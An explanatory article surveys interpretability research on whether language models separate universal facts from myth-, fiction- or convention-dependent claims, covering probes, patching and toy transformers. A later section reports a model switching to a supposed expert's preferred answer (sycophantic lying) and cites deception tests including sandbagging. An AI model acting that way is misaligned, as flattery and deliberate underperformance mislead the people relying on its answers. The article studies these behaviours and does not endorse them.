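# Do neural networks store universal facts and convention-dependent beliefs in different places?

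## Universal facts, conditional truths and three meanings of "place"

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. The text includes physics textbooks, scripture, sagas, novels and the science of earlier centuries, and the model learns something from all of them. A current model will say that heated air causes thunder and that Thor carries a hammer. Researchers have spent several years studying whether models internally mark statements as true or false. They have given much less attention to the narrower question of whether claims that hold everywhere and claims that hold only within a religion, story, period or custom are in different places in the network. No published study appears to have matched universal facts with religious or folkloric claims and compared them layer by layer, so much of the evidence comes from experiments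 designed for other purposes.

### One claim in four forms

Take four sentences about thunder:

- Lightning heats the air, and the sudden expansion of that air makes thunder.
- Thor makes thunder.
- In Norse mythology, Thor makes thunder.
- Thor does not make thunder.

The sentence about heated air is a universal fact, meaning that its truth does not depend on whose beliefs, story or tradition is under discussion. "Thor makes thunder" is a conditional truth. It counts as true only within a frame, here Norse mythology, and is false as a plain claim about the weather. "In Norse mythology, Thor makes thunder" includes the frame, which makes it a universal fact about a tradition. It is true for a pagan, a Catholic and a physicist alike, because it reports what the myths contain. The denial, "Thor does not make thunder", is true of the weather but false of the myth, and its wording does not show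 which is meant.

Philosophers met this problem in sentences such as "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective", which passes as a quiz answer although no such detective ever lived. One promising diagnosis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fiction* (2019), is that listeners supply a silent "In the Holmes stories". Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treated that prefix as an operator that a speaker may say or omit. On his analysis, "in fiction f, A" is true when A holds in certain possible worlds. In these worlds someone tells f as known fact, and they otherwise differ as little as possible from our world or, in a second version, from the world as f's original community believed it to be. The second version seems to fit mythology better, though Lewis was writing about fiction, and believers in a living faith do not regard their doctrine as a story with the prefix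 left off.

A model could therefore hold only the framed version ("in the myth, Thor makes thunder") and drop the prefix in its output, as people do. It would then contain no conditional truths, only universal facts about traditions. A sentence's topic is also a poor guide to whether its truth depends on a frame. "Conan Doyle created Holmes" is true outright, so a detector that responds to every sentence about Holmes detects only the topic.

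Truth and endorsement within a frame vary independently, as two examples show, one from nineteenth-century physics and one from the Holmes stories:

| | Endorsed within the frame | Rejected within the frame |
|---|---|---|
| **True outright** | Light travels at a finite speed. London is in England. | Light needs no medium. Sherlock Holmes never lived. |
| **False outright** | An aether carries light. Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective. | Light arrives instantly. Sherlock Holmes was a plodding policeman. |

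Most collections of test statements contain only true claims that are generally accepted and false claims that are generally rejected, so a detector of truth and a detector of acceptance give identical answers on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that this is hard to avoid because a test needs settled, unambiguous claims, and on settled claims truth coincides with other properties a detector could track, such as acceptance by the scientific community or belief among most Westerners.

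When asked directly, models do not treat religious claims as plain falsehoods. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), established scientific claims started at 82 to 89 points and real-world religious claims at 27 to 45, well above the bottom of the scale. The religious ratings were also less stable in some models. An informant's good record of forecasting a river, which has no bearing on theology, moved DeepSeek's ratings of claims about God and the afterlife by 31.5 points, but moved those of Haiku, Qwen and Llama by less than 5. These ratings measure behaviour, however, and a middling rating could come from a middling internal signal or from a sharp signal that the model reports cautiously.

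### Where convention blurs the contrast

A convention is something true because people agree on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes conventions as "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the non-human world determines them. Examples include driving on the right, money and, on many accounts, the meanings of words. Conventional truths differ from conditional ones, though they look alike. If social convention makes a house mine, it is simply true that I own it, without adding "according to my society".

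A conventional truth can become a conditional one. Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange between the two philosophers, starts from Searle's contrast between brute facts, such as the existence of the planet Earth, and institutional facts, such as the existence of Utah. Institutional facts arise when people collectively count some X as a Y in a context C. Smith objects that Colorado's border is an abstract line, with no physical X on the ground to count as a border. He also points to territory that India and China both claim, which counts as Indian in one context and Chinese in another. Nobody can state which country it belongs to without choosing a side or naming a frame.

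Geography of this kind is standard material in research on truth inside language models. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) built its main datasets from the locations of cities, the English meanings of Spanish words, and comparisons between numbers. City locations and word meanings are both conventions. The dataset labels "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, for example, but Russia, which annexed the city in 2014, denies it. Only the number comparisons come close to universal facts. Even the statement that water boils at 100 degrees depends on the Celsius scale. A statement's status can also change. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's example was the equation of kinetic energy with ½mv², which began as true by definition in Newtonian mechanics but is false in Einstein's.

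### What "place" can mean in a network

The transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to show what a layer does. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "in" can take in information from the vectors at "New" and "Orleans". A feed-forward block, which is a small ordinary neural network, then processes each token's vector separately. Attention and the feed-forward block each add their results to the vector they received, and this running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and "Louisiana" should get a high probability. *PatchLens*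 (2026), a browser tool for non-specialists, displays the residual stream as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Below, h is the vector in one cell of that grid.

"Place" can mean the weights, the numbers that are set by training and stay the same for every prompt. A piece of knowledge has a place in this sense if changing certain weights changes that knowledge and little else. "Place" can also mean depth, the layer at which a property of the current sentence, such as its truth or its frame, becomes readable in the activations. These are the vectors in the grid, which the network computes afresh each time. Finally, "place" can mean a direction. Each h is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a property such as truth can lie along one line through that space, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

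An answer in one of these senses does not settle the others. A model could store its knowledge of Norse myth and thermodynamics in different weights and still represent claims about both as true or false along one shared direction. It could also retrieve both with the same weights and separate them in a later layer. If a belief becomes readable only in late layers, that is weak evidence that it is stored there, because the knowledge may come from early weights and reach the token under study only after several rounds of attention.

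### Linear probes and the truth direction

To look for a direction, researchers use a linear probe, a method that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to an influential early example by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model, saves h from one layer, and fits a vector w and a number b so that

score = w · h + b

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. The model itself does not change. The vector w is the direction and b merely sets the threshold. Fitting a new probe at every layer gives a curve of readability against depth.

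The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; a value well under 0.5 means that the direction is reversed for those statements. AUROC ignores b, and that matters for conditional truths. If every mythological sentence scored below every scientific one, but endorsed mythological sentences still scored above rejected ones, AUROC computed within mythology would be high even though a fixed threshold would classify all of the mythology as false.

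There is a simpler way to get w, which is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. They preferred it to logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a probe, because of what happens when another property varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to that of truth. Logistic regression tilts w away from the interfering property, which can improve the classification but means that w no longer points along truth. The difference of means avoids the tilt as long as the other property varies independently of truth. To classify new data of the same kind, they add the tilt back using the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, but they keep the untilted vector as the candidate direction. A frame could well be such an interfering property.

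Earlier linear probes had given hints of a truth direction, but they were fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein report that one well-known set of probes had over 80% accuracy on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once the statements included negations. Marks and Tegmark found stronger evidence in tests of three LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger ones, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. Arithmetic and vocabulary have little in common apart from truth value, so this is fairly direct evidence that universal facts and conventions share a direction, at least in part.

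They also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference-of-means vector from city statements and their negations to the activations of false translations moved the model's answers 85% of the way to those it gives for true ones. Subtracting the vector from true translations moved the answers 97% of the way to false. Directions from logistic regression on the same data moved them 33% and 52% of the way, respectively. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why such a direction forms: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so telling them from false ones helps to predict the text that follows.

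None of this evidence covers mythology. Every statement in the curated datasets was uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from what is "commonly believed".

### Why readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract a property from h, but the rest of the network may not use that property. The information can also be present when a probe fails, in a form that no linear probe picks up. Probes can even succeed by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which the labels for words are random. If a probe also does well on those, we learn little about the model from it.

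Interventions come closer to showing where a network uses information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. Marks and Tegmark saved the grid for a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and pasted its cells one at a time into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Three groups of cells raised the odds of "TRUE" over "FALSE". One lay over the city's name, and another lay at the end of the prompt, where the answer was already forming. The third lay over the statement's last word and its full stop, and they took it to hold the truth value of the whole sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring such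 effects by the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the right and wrong answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

The logit lens needs no training and no second prompt. It multiplies h from an intermediate layer by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score words, which shows the words that score highest at that layer. With "In Norse mythology, thunder comes from", it would show the layer at which "Thor" becomes the highest-scoring word. It can miss information that is not yet encoded as an upcoming word. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026).

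Concept erasure removes a property from a model's activations to test whether the model's behaviour changes. For two classes, it replaces each activation h with h − (h · d)d, where d is the difference between the class means, scaled to length one. The two classes then have the same mean, and by a theorem that Marks and Tegmark take from Nora Belrose and colleagues, no linear probe fitted to the altered activations can beat a constant guess. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that linear signal.

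Information that a probe can read from a model's activations can have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked these by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random features. This is one model at one layer, but it is enough reason not to treat a high AUROC for "mythological" as proof that the model uses any such label when it answers.

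### Three hypotheses

The network may store universal facts and convention-dependent beliefs separately. If so, editing the weights behind the Norse account of thunder should leave the network's knowledge of the physics of thunder intact, and readability should vary with depth differently for the two kinds of claim, even when wording and familiarity match. A probe trained on science should do little better than 0.5 at ranking endorsed mythology above rejected mythology. Differences in topic could produce the same results, since chemistry and geography may also sit in different weights. A gap between science and myth therefore supports this hypothesis only if it is larger than the gap between two sciences.

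A simpler arrangement would have one shared truth signal and a separate signal for the frame. Along one direction, "Thor makes thunder" would score as false, and the same words after "In Norse mythology" would score as true. Another direction would indicate whether a frame is in force. Erasing the frame direction should return the framed sentence to the bare sentence's score and leave the scores of physics statements unchanged. Herrmann and Levinstein call for this kind of shared truth signal when they require uniformity, meaning that the same decoding works across subject matters.

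The signal may instead be one of plausibility or coherence, which tracks neither truth nor frame. "Thor makes thunder" would then score high with or without its prefix, because the words go together, and "Thor does not make thunder" would score low although it is true. Some of Marks and Tegmark's results support this possibility. They suggest that some models may represent "close association", as between Beijing and China, instead of truth, and Thor is at least as closely associated with thunder. A direction they derived from likely and unlikely text, with no facts involved, still moved the 13-billion-parameter model 70% of the way from false to true, perhaps because likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the translation data. But probes trained on that text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones, such as negations, so the truth probes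 must detect more than word probability. Coherence is harder to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that sentences true only "at world w" can be as consistent with one another as actual truths are, and a mythology is close to being such a world.

More than one of these hypotheses could hold in the same network at different depths. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction separating true from false negations of those statements, as an association signal would produce. The two directions were roughly perpendicular by about layer 12 and lined up in later layers, as a truth signal would require.

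## Why conditional truths may be harder to separate: the theoretical arguments

A language model's basic training does not label sentences as true, so if a truth direction forms, it presumably forms because it helps the model predict text. This explanation works fairly well for universal facts but is less clear for conditional truths. In a saga or a catechism, the tradition the text belongs to may be more useful for predicting it than whether its sentences are true.

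### How predicting text could produce a truth signal

Ravfogel and colleagues use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the assumption that true statements cluster together in text, as do false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore raise the probability of "flat" when predicting the second.

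The evidence for the assumption comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the mentions were marked as events that certainly did not happen. For pairs of mentions from the same article, both were marked this way in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is fairly weak support, since an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

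To test the idea without the complications of real text, they built an artificial language. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes but ignores the first pair can expect the second attribute to be correct only with probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first pair can tell whether to rely on its memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, the check saves

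H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on each prediction of the second attribute. The saving is one full bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The generator defines the "correct" attribute as the one that most often accompanies the subject in training, regardless of what is true in the world. If the data nearly always paired France with Rome, Rome would count as true.

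### Inside the toy transformer

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one attention layer and no feed-forward block. After attention comes layer normalisation, a standard step that here rescales each vector to length one. Training gives the attention weights a particular structure. A subject x contributes the attribute memorised for it, written g(x), and subtracts itself. An attribute y contributes the subject it belongs to, g⁻¹(y), and also subtracts itself. A token that attends to both receives

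−α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

where e stands for a token's input vector, u for its output vector, and the coefficients are positive. For "capital of France, Paris", the subject that belongs to Paris is the capital of France, so the first two terms cancel, and so do the last two. For "capital of France, Rome" nothing cancels, and the vector keeps four leftover terms for France, Italy, Paris and Rome.

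Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference along one direction. Suppose the cancellation is exact and every remaining component has size 1. At the attribute's token, the true vector has a token component and a position component, so its length is √2. The false vector also has the four leftover components, so its length is √6. After rescaling, the position component is 0.71 in the true case and 0.41 in the false one, and a linear probe can separate the two cases with a threshold between these values. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair.

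Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at that token. Their proof takes two true pairs and swaps the attributes to make two false ones. The vectors of the true pairs have the same sum as the vectors of the false pairs, so any linear probe gives both groups the same total score and cannot score both true pairs higher than both false ones. The moon-deity example below has the same structure.

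A one-layer network with every part trained, on data with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the attributes and predicted over 99% of the true examples correctly. It was just as confident on false examples, where the memorised attributes did not help. True and false contexts abruptly became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute after a false pair. The separation emerged later with 99.9% true examples. It did not emerge in this fully trained network with only true examples, so it seems to need some disagreement in the data.

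In four of five runs with three layers, the network first marked truth at the attribute token and then copied the mark to the second subject in the next layer. A probe at the second subject would have found truth one layer after the network computed it.

### Checks on larger models

The first check replaced the artificial tokens with pairs of short English statements from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. The statements in each pair were either both true or both false. Small transformers with feed-forward blocks went through the same two phases. Each network learned a single relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether one signal would cover several relations, let alone several mythologies.

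Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Replacing two true sentences before a statement with two false ones cut the probability of the correct completion by a factor of 4.55. Adding a multiple of the difference-of-means truth vector at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. The model's predictions therefore depend on whether the preceding text is true, though these results do not show that the toy mechanism is responsible.

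Evidence about timing comes from saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, where the probe had to say whether the four preceding statements were true or false:

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorisation comes first, but the phases overlap and no change is abrupt. The truth signal also builds up gradually across many layers of Pythia, with no sign that normalisation creates it. The toy model shows one way a truth signal can arise, and is presented as no more than that.

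The results in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) make a tidy progression from memory to truth look less secure. The researchers showed checkpoints of the OLMo3 models obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. During training, the models switched repeatedly between following what is true and following what merely sounds true. The swings in the wider test suite were large. On one arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 81% to 0% and back within about 40 billion tokens. These results are behavioural, and a probe might find a steadier signal inside the models, but they make it risky to generalise from a single checkpoint.

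### From truth to agreement with the surrounding text

Ravfogel and colleagues do not discuss religion or mythology, so extending their argument to either is an inference. Claims in such texts also appear near others of the same kind. A page that mentions Thor's hammer is likely to mention Odin and unlikely to mention Zeus, so a model that identifies the frame will predict the rest of the page better. If Greek and Norse pages are equally common and give the moon deity different sexes, knowing the frame reduces prediction loss on that question by one bit, compared with 0.08 bits for knowing the truth value in the toy world with 99% true examples. Training could therefore favor tracking frames more strongly than tracking truth, at least for claims on which the frames differ and in text where the frame is not already obvious.

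The falsehoods in the toy data also differ from those in mythology because they are random attributes, which contradict everything the network has memorised. Norse texts repeat the same claims about the same gods, so a network can memorise them as easily as it memorises capitals. If it has stored both "female" and "male" for the moon deity, a check against memory would flag "the moon deity is a goat" but would not rule out either stored answer.

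The closest experimental evidence that a model can treat coherent falsehoods like truths comes from Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the generator could have written. A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the correct and false solutions were equally long. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

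Krestnikov also rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and rewritten text preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, no better than chance. In the mathematical data, preference depended on frequency, and when the coherent false system made up 80% of the examples, the model preferred it in 90% of pairs. The correct answer had a slight advantage, with 55.6% of the probability, when a consistent rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception, and he leaves competing real-world knowledge systems as an open question. The experiments show that training need not favour truth over a coherent alternative. Because they measure only outputs, they do not show whether the network represents the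 two systems differently inside.

Coherence can also mislead researchers. Contrast-consistent search tries to find a truth direction without labels by looking for one that gives a statement and its contradiction confident, opposite scores. A direction that tracks what is accepted in Greek myth meets that requirement as well as one that tracks truth, because in the myth, too, one of the two holds and the other doesn't. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration in which the method picked up whether a character in the prompt agreed with the statement. In the paper's own tests on politicians' statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

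However, consistency alone is not enough. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and predictable from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, a rule unrelated to the model's existing notion of a good poem. A model has probably learned a famous mythology well enough for such a method to find it, but may not have learned an obscure cult's beliefs that well.

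### The moon deity: a product that a linear probe cannot see

The Greek moon goddess is Selene, and the Norse moon god is Máni. Let c be +1 for the claim "the moon deity is female" and −1 for "the moon deity is male". Let f be +1 for the Greek frame and −1 for the Norse one. The claim is true in the frame exactly when c × f is +1.

| Claim | Frame | c | f | c × f | Accepted? | Score c + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
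| Female | Greek | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes | 2 |
| Male | Greek | −1 | +1 | −1 | No | 0 |
| Female | Norse | +1 | −1 | −1 | No | 0 |
| Male | Norse | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes | −2 |

A linear probe that can read only c and f computes the score w₁c + w₂f + b. Whatever the weights, the scores of the two accepted cases add up to 2b, and so do those of the two rejected cases. No threshold can therefore separate the accepted cases from the rejected ones, and the probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. With the scores in the last column and a threshold of 1, it correctly accepts the female Greek deity and rejects the two mismatches, but wrongly rejects Máni.

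The probe's AUROC is only 0.5, because the score of 2 ranks above both zeros and the score of −2 ranks below both. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights. A researcher who reported only the 75% accuracy would seem to have found a partial signal of acceptance, although the probe's ranking contains none.

If the network has already computed the match m = c × f and represents it along its own direction, a linear probe can use that direction to classify all four cases. A successful linear probe for framed truth is therefore evidence that some earlier layer has combined the claim with its frame.

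Universal facts need matching too. "Paris" is neither true nor false until the network combines it with "the capital of France", which is why a linear probe fails on the swapped pairs in the toy model before normalisation. A conditional truth gives the network one more thing to combine, the frame. The network may avoid this extra work by treating "the Greek moon deity" as a single subject, converting it early on into something like "Selene", and then retrieving Selene's sex like any other fact. The claim would then be no harder to separate than one about a capital city.

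Networks seem to compute combinations of features often. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true, and "claim and frame do not match" is an XOR. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Marks's observation that directions for the XOR of two features are common in language models. In the paper's small example network, reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large, overall, as reading one of the original features. Standard methods for fitting a probe penalise large weights, so the probe will tend to use the simpler feature.

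This affects how to interpret a failed transfer between mythologies. On Greek sentences alone, "female" and "matches the frame" coincide, and a probe may learn either of them:

- If it learns only the match, it also ranks the Norse claims perfectly.
- If it learns only "female", it ranks them backwards, with an AUROC of 0.
- If it gives both equal weight, its score is c + m, which is zero for every Norse claim, and its AUROC is 0.5.

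Separate storage would also give an AUROC of 0.5, but this network represents acceptance in the same way for both mythologies. Training the probe on both at once would avoid the mistake of inferring separate storage.

Text often does not state its frame, so the network must estimate it from names or other clues before it can compute a match. If p is the probability that the text is Greek, the best estimate of f is 2p − 1. A mention of Helios, Selene's brother, might raise p to 0.9 and the estimate to 0.8, so the match signal would keep most of its strength. A mention of Mundilfari, the father of Máni, might lower the estimate to −0.8 and favour "male". Without clues, the signal vanishes if p is 0.5, but if Greek mythology is more common in the training data, "female" becomes the default. A plain reading, on which no moon deity exists, would favour neither claim.

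A probe can also use names as a shortcut, associating "Selene" with "female" without any representation of Greek mythology as a frame. Test sentences therefore need to pair the names with both claims, and some should describe the deity without naming it.

### The persona account

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation. It proposes that a model groups the sources in its training data by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Reliable sources form one cluster, a "truthful persona". When the model reads a prompt, it infers which cluster the speaker belongs to and continues the text accordingly.

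They tested this on Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe given only the question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65% at layer 17. The effect is modest, and the wording of the questions may account for much of it, since many contain a false presupposition.

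Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training the model on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74% as rated by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% as rated by people. Training on ordinary question-and-answer data did not produce this rise. Truthfulness also improved on a category that included superstitions, myths and fairy tales, even when Joshi and colleagues left that category out of training. But they define truthful text by what most experts in a field accept, so the model was learning to stop answering as if a myth were true, rather than to answer correctly within the myth.

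Their arithmetic experiment comes closer to conditional truth. Each made-up operator has two interpretations, so "3 op 2" might be 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. An agent's name at the start of the equation indicates which interpretation is likely. The experimenters picked the "true" interpretation at random, and neither answer is mathematically more correct, so an agent works much like a frame.

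When some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none, small transformers correctly extended an agent's truthfulness or untruthfulness to an operator they had never seen that agent use. This generalization failed when each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. The model gave false answers even for the most truthful of the new agents, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operator. Rival religions seem closer to the second case because each endorses its own set of claims, although real religions overlap more than the agents did.

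Joshi and colleagues also probed the network for both answers just before it replied. The probes recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, well above the controls, whichever kind of agent was speaking. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. If larger models handle myths in this way, they would represent both "female" and "male" for the moon deity, and the frame would select between them late in the computation. This is a considerable extrapolation from a four-layer network that receives the speaker's identity as a token.

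Ravfogel and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a simple, measurable version of the persona idea, but they argue that stylistic clues are unnecessary. True and false examples in their artificial language use the same tokens, and no token names the speaker, yet a truth signal still emerges. This shows that the signal can emerge without style, though large models may still use style, which is abundant in real text. They also treat the persona account narrowly, as a claim about word choice, whereas Joshi and colleagues included agreement on facts among the features that could bind a cluster together.

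### What each account predicts

Neither paper tests a religion or a mythology, so the predictions in this table are inferences from the accounts:

| Change to the text | Truth co-occurrence | Persona | Agreement with the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put "Light needs no medium" into a nineteenth-century aether treatise | The claim still scores as true | Its score falls if the treatise sounds unreliable | Its score falls |
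| Move "The moon deity is male" from a Greek text to a Norse one | Little change; the commoner answer in training scores higher | Little change if both texts sound equally reliable | Its score rises |
| Rewrite a passage in a different style with the same claims | No change | The score changes | No change |

The aether sentence is the most useful test of whether a supposed truth direction merely tracks agreement, because the claim is true but the surrounding text contradicts it. Experiments that measure how context shifts a probe's scores are relevant to this test. Role-play experiments are relevant to the persona account because they change the speaker and keep the question the same. On depth, truth co-occurrence suggests that a claim's truth becomes readable once the network has retrieved the relevant fact, while a persona should be readable before the claim begins. Agreement with a frame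 depends on both the claim and the frame, so it should become readable in later layers for conditional truths than for universal facts of equal familiarity, unless the network has already resolved "the Norse moon deity" to Máni.

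## Probes compared across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth

"Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story but false as a claim about the real world. The truthfulness spectrum study of early 2026, the closest controlled comparison of kinds of truth, found that a probe trained on facts about planets and capital cities also sorts fictional claims well. If the probe's truth direction followed only the real-world reading, it would be no help with claims about Peter Pan or would sort them backwards. The study also found directions in the same layer that work for only one kind of truth. It is named after the hypothesis that truth directions range from general to specific. Three of its researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), later extended its main geometric result to other models, layers and subjects in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*.

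### The five sets of statements

| Kind | What makes a claim true | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The meanings of the words | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | How the world happens to be | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | Valid inference or a formal relation | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
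| Fictional | The story | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Broad agreement about an action | "This is wrong", said of a widely condemned act | "This is not wrong", said of the same act |

Only the fictional set consists of fully conditional truths. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) reused the statements in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* and called fictional truth "canon-relative rather than world-relative". The ethical labels record what people broadly accept, so they are closer to convention than to universal fact.

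For each kind of truth except ethical, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write 300 to 600 true claims. The empirical prompt called for basic, widely known and uncontroversial facts. Gemini then made the true claims false by adding "not", changing a quantity, swapping in an opposite or substituting wrong information, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. The ethical items are short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral judgements. The five sets contain about 8,000 items in total.

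The categories overlap a little. "Paris is the capital of France" counts as empirical although it is a convention, and "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O" counts as definitional although chemists had to discover it. Some of the transfer between these two sets may occur because they contain similar claims.

### How the researchers trained the probes

Each definitional, empirical, logical or fictional claim appeared as the assistant's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact." The researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors over the reply's tokens and fitted a logistic-regression probe to the averages. Most of the results come from layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The study also covered an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, each in base and chat-trained versions.

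The researchers chose the layer and the averaging method that gave the best average AUROC across different kinds of truth, so the transfer results are close to a best case for a shared representation of truth. Results at another layer could differ, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that transfer can change with depth even where probes score almost perfectly on their own kind of statement.

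Two further sets contained lies. For sycophantic lying, the researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again after a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. Each such case has a matching control in which the same expert prefers the model's original answer. This set has about 4,000 items. The "expectation-inverted" set has about 600 and uses scenarios in which a statement's literal truth doesn't match its honesty in context. The study also used existing tests of deception in role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

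### Which probes transferred

Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical or fictional claims also worked well on the other three types. For example, the probe trained on definitional claims reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. The smaller Llama showed a similar pattern.

The same probes failed on both kinds of lying, and a probe trained on sycophantic lying reached only 0.60 on definitions. The format may be part of the difficulty, because a sycophantic reply contains little more than the claim that the best answer is D, and whether that is true depends on a question several lines earlier. The failure on expectation-inverted lying matters more for conditional truth, because in that case the context changes what counts as an honest reply. A probe that works on famous stories may still fail when the surrounding text reverses which replies count as honest.

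A probe trained on all the data closed most of these gaps. On each set, it did nearly as well as the best probe trained on a single set, even on the deception tests, which were not in its training data. So one direction can work well across all the sets, although training on any single set does not find it.

The arrangement also depends on the model's training. The directions for sycophantic lying and for other kinds of falsehood were closer together in the base versions than in the chat versions. For the Qwen models, this difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

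### Why two directions can look unrelated and still agree

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it was near zero for most pairs of sets, including pairs with excellent transfer. A linear fit between ordinary cosine and transfer AUROC had an R² of only 0.56.

The researchers replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probe directions u and v,

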